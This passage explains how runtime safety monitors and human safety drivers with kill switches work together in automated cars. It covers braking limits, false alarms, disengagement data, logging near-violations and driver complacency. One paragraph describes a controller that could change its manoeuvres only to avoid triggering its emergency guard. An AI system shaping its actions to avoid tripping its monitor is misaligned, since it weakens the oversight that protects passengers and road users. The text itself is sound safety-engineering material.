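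Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two detections in a row before the monitor brakes, since a snowflake or stray reflection seldom lasts for two checks. This adds 0.1 seconds to the delay and raises the limit at 50 km/h from 19.3 to 20.7 metres. They can also make the controller take the monitor into account. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a controller that correctly recognises a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, while the emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. The controller could change lanes early to prevent this, but the only reason for the manoeuvre would be to avoid triggering the guard.

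### A monitor and a person together

Monitors and people have different weaknesses, as the table shows.

| | Monitor | Person with a kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can brake about 0.4 s after detecting a danger | Needs about 1.5 s when alert, and much longer when distracted |
| Unusual situations | Detects only what its engineers provided for | Can recognise smoke, a police officer's signal or a frightened passenger |
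| Independence | Strong with its own sensors, computer and power supply; weak if it uses the controller's list of objects | Has separate senses and judgement, but may stop watching a controller that rarely fails |
| Certification | The distance rule is easy to verify, but perception is hard | The switch is easy to certify, but the person's response is hard to measure |

Forrai and colleagues found that, in reports from companies testing automated cars in California, test drivers started 89 per cent of disengagements (switches from automated to manual driving) and the automated systems started 11 per cent. This suggests that the systems' own checks missed many situations that worried the drivers. Test drivers often take over as a precaution, though, so they did not necessarily detect eight times as many dangers as the systems did.

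The monitor is better suited to dangers that leave about a second to act, while the person is better suited to slower problems that nobody wrote a limit for. This division also makes the safety driver's work easier. The controller described earlier usually brakes 35 metres from a queue but sometimes waits until 25, which forces her to act before she can tell whether it has failed. With a monitor that brakes at about 19 metres, she can let the controller brake late, because the monitor can still stop the car if the controller doesn't brake at all.

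The monitor and the kill switch can use the same brakes, but the switch must work even if the monitor has crashed. A safety driver who sees an empty road should be able to override a false alarm with the accelerator. A remote operator sees the road with a delay, so it is safer for the vehicle to stop first and for the operator to decide when it may move again, as in the dependability cage.

The monitor can also record how close the car comes to its limits. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. If a retrained controller breaks this rule twice as often as the old one, engineers can investigate before anyone is hurt, even if no safety driver has pressed the switch.

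Adding a monitor may make safety drivers less attentive. A driver who knows that the car will brake for queuing traffic may also stop watching for smoke or a police officer, which the monitor can't recognise. Makers therefore need to measure how drivers respond with the monitor switched on, including when they stage failures that it would miss.
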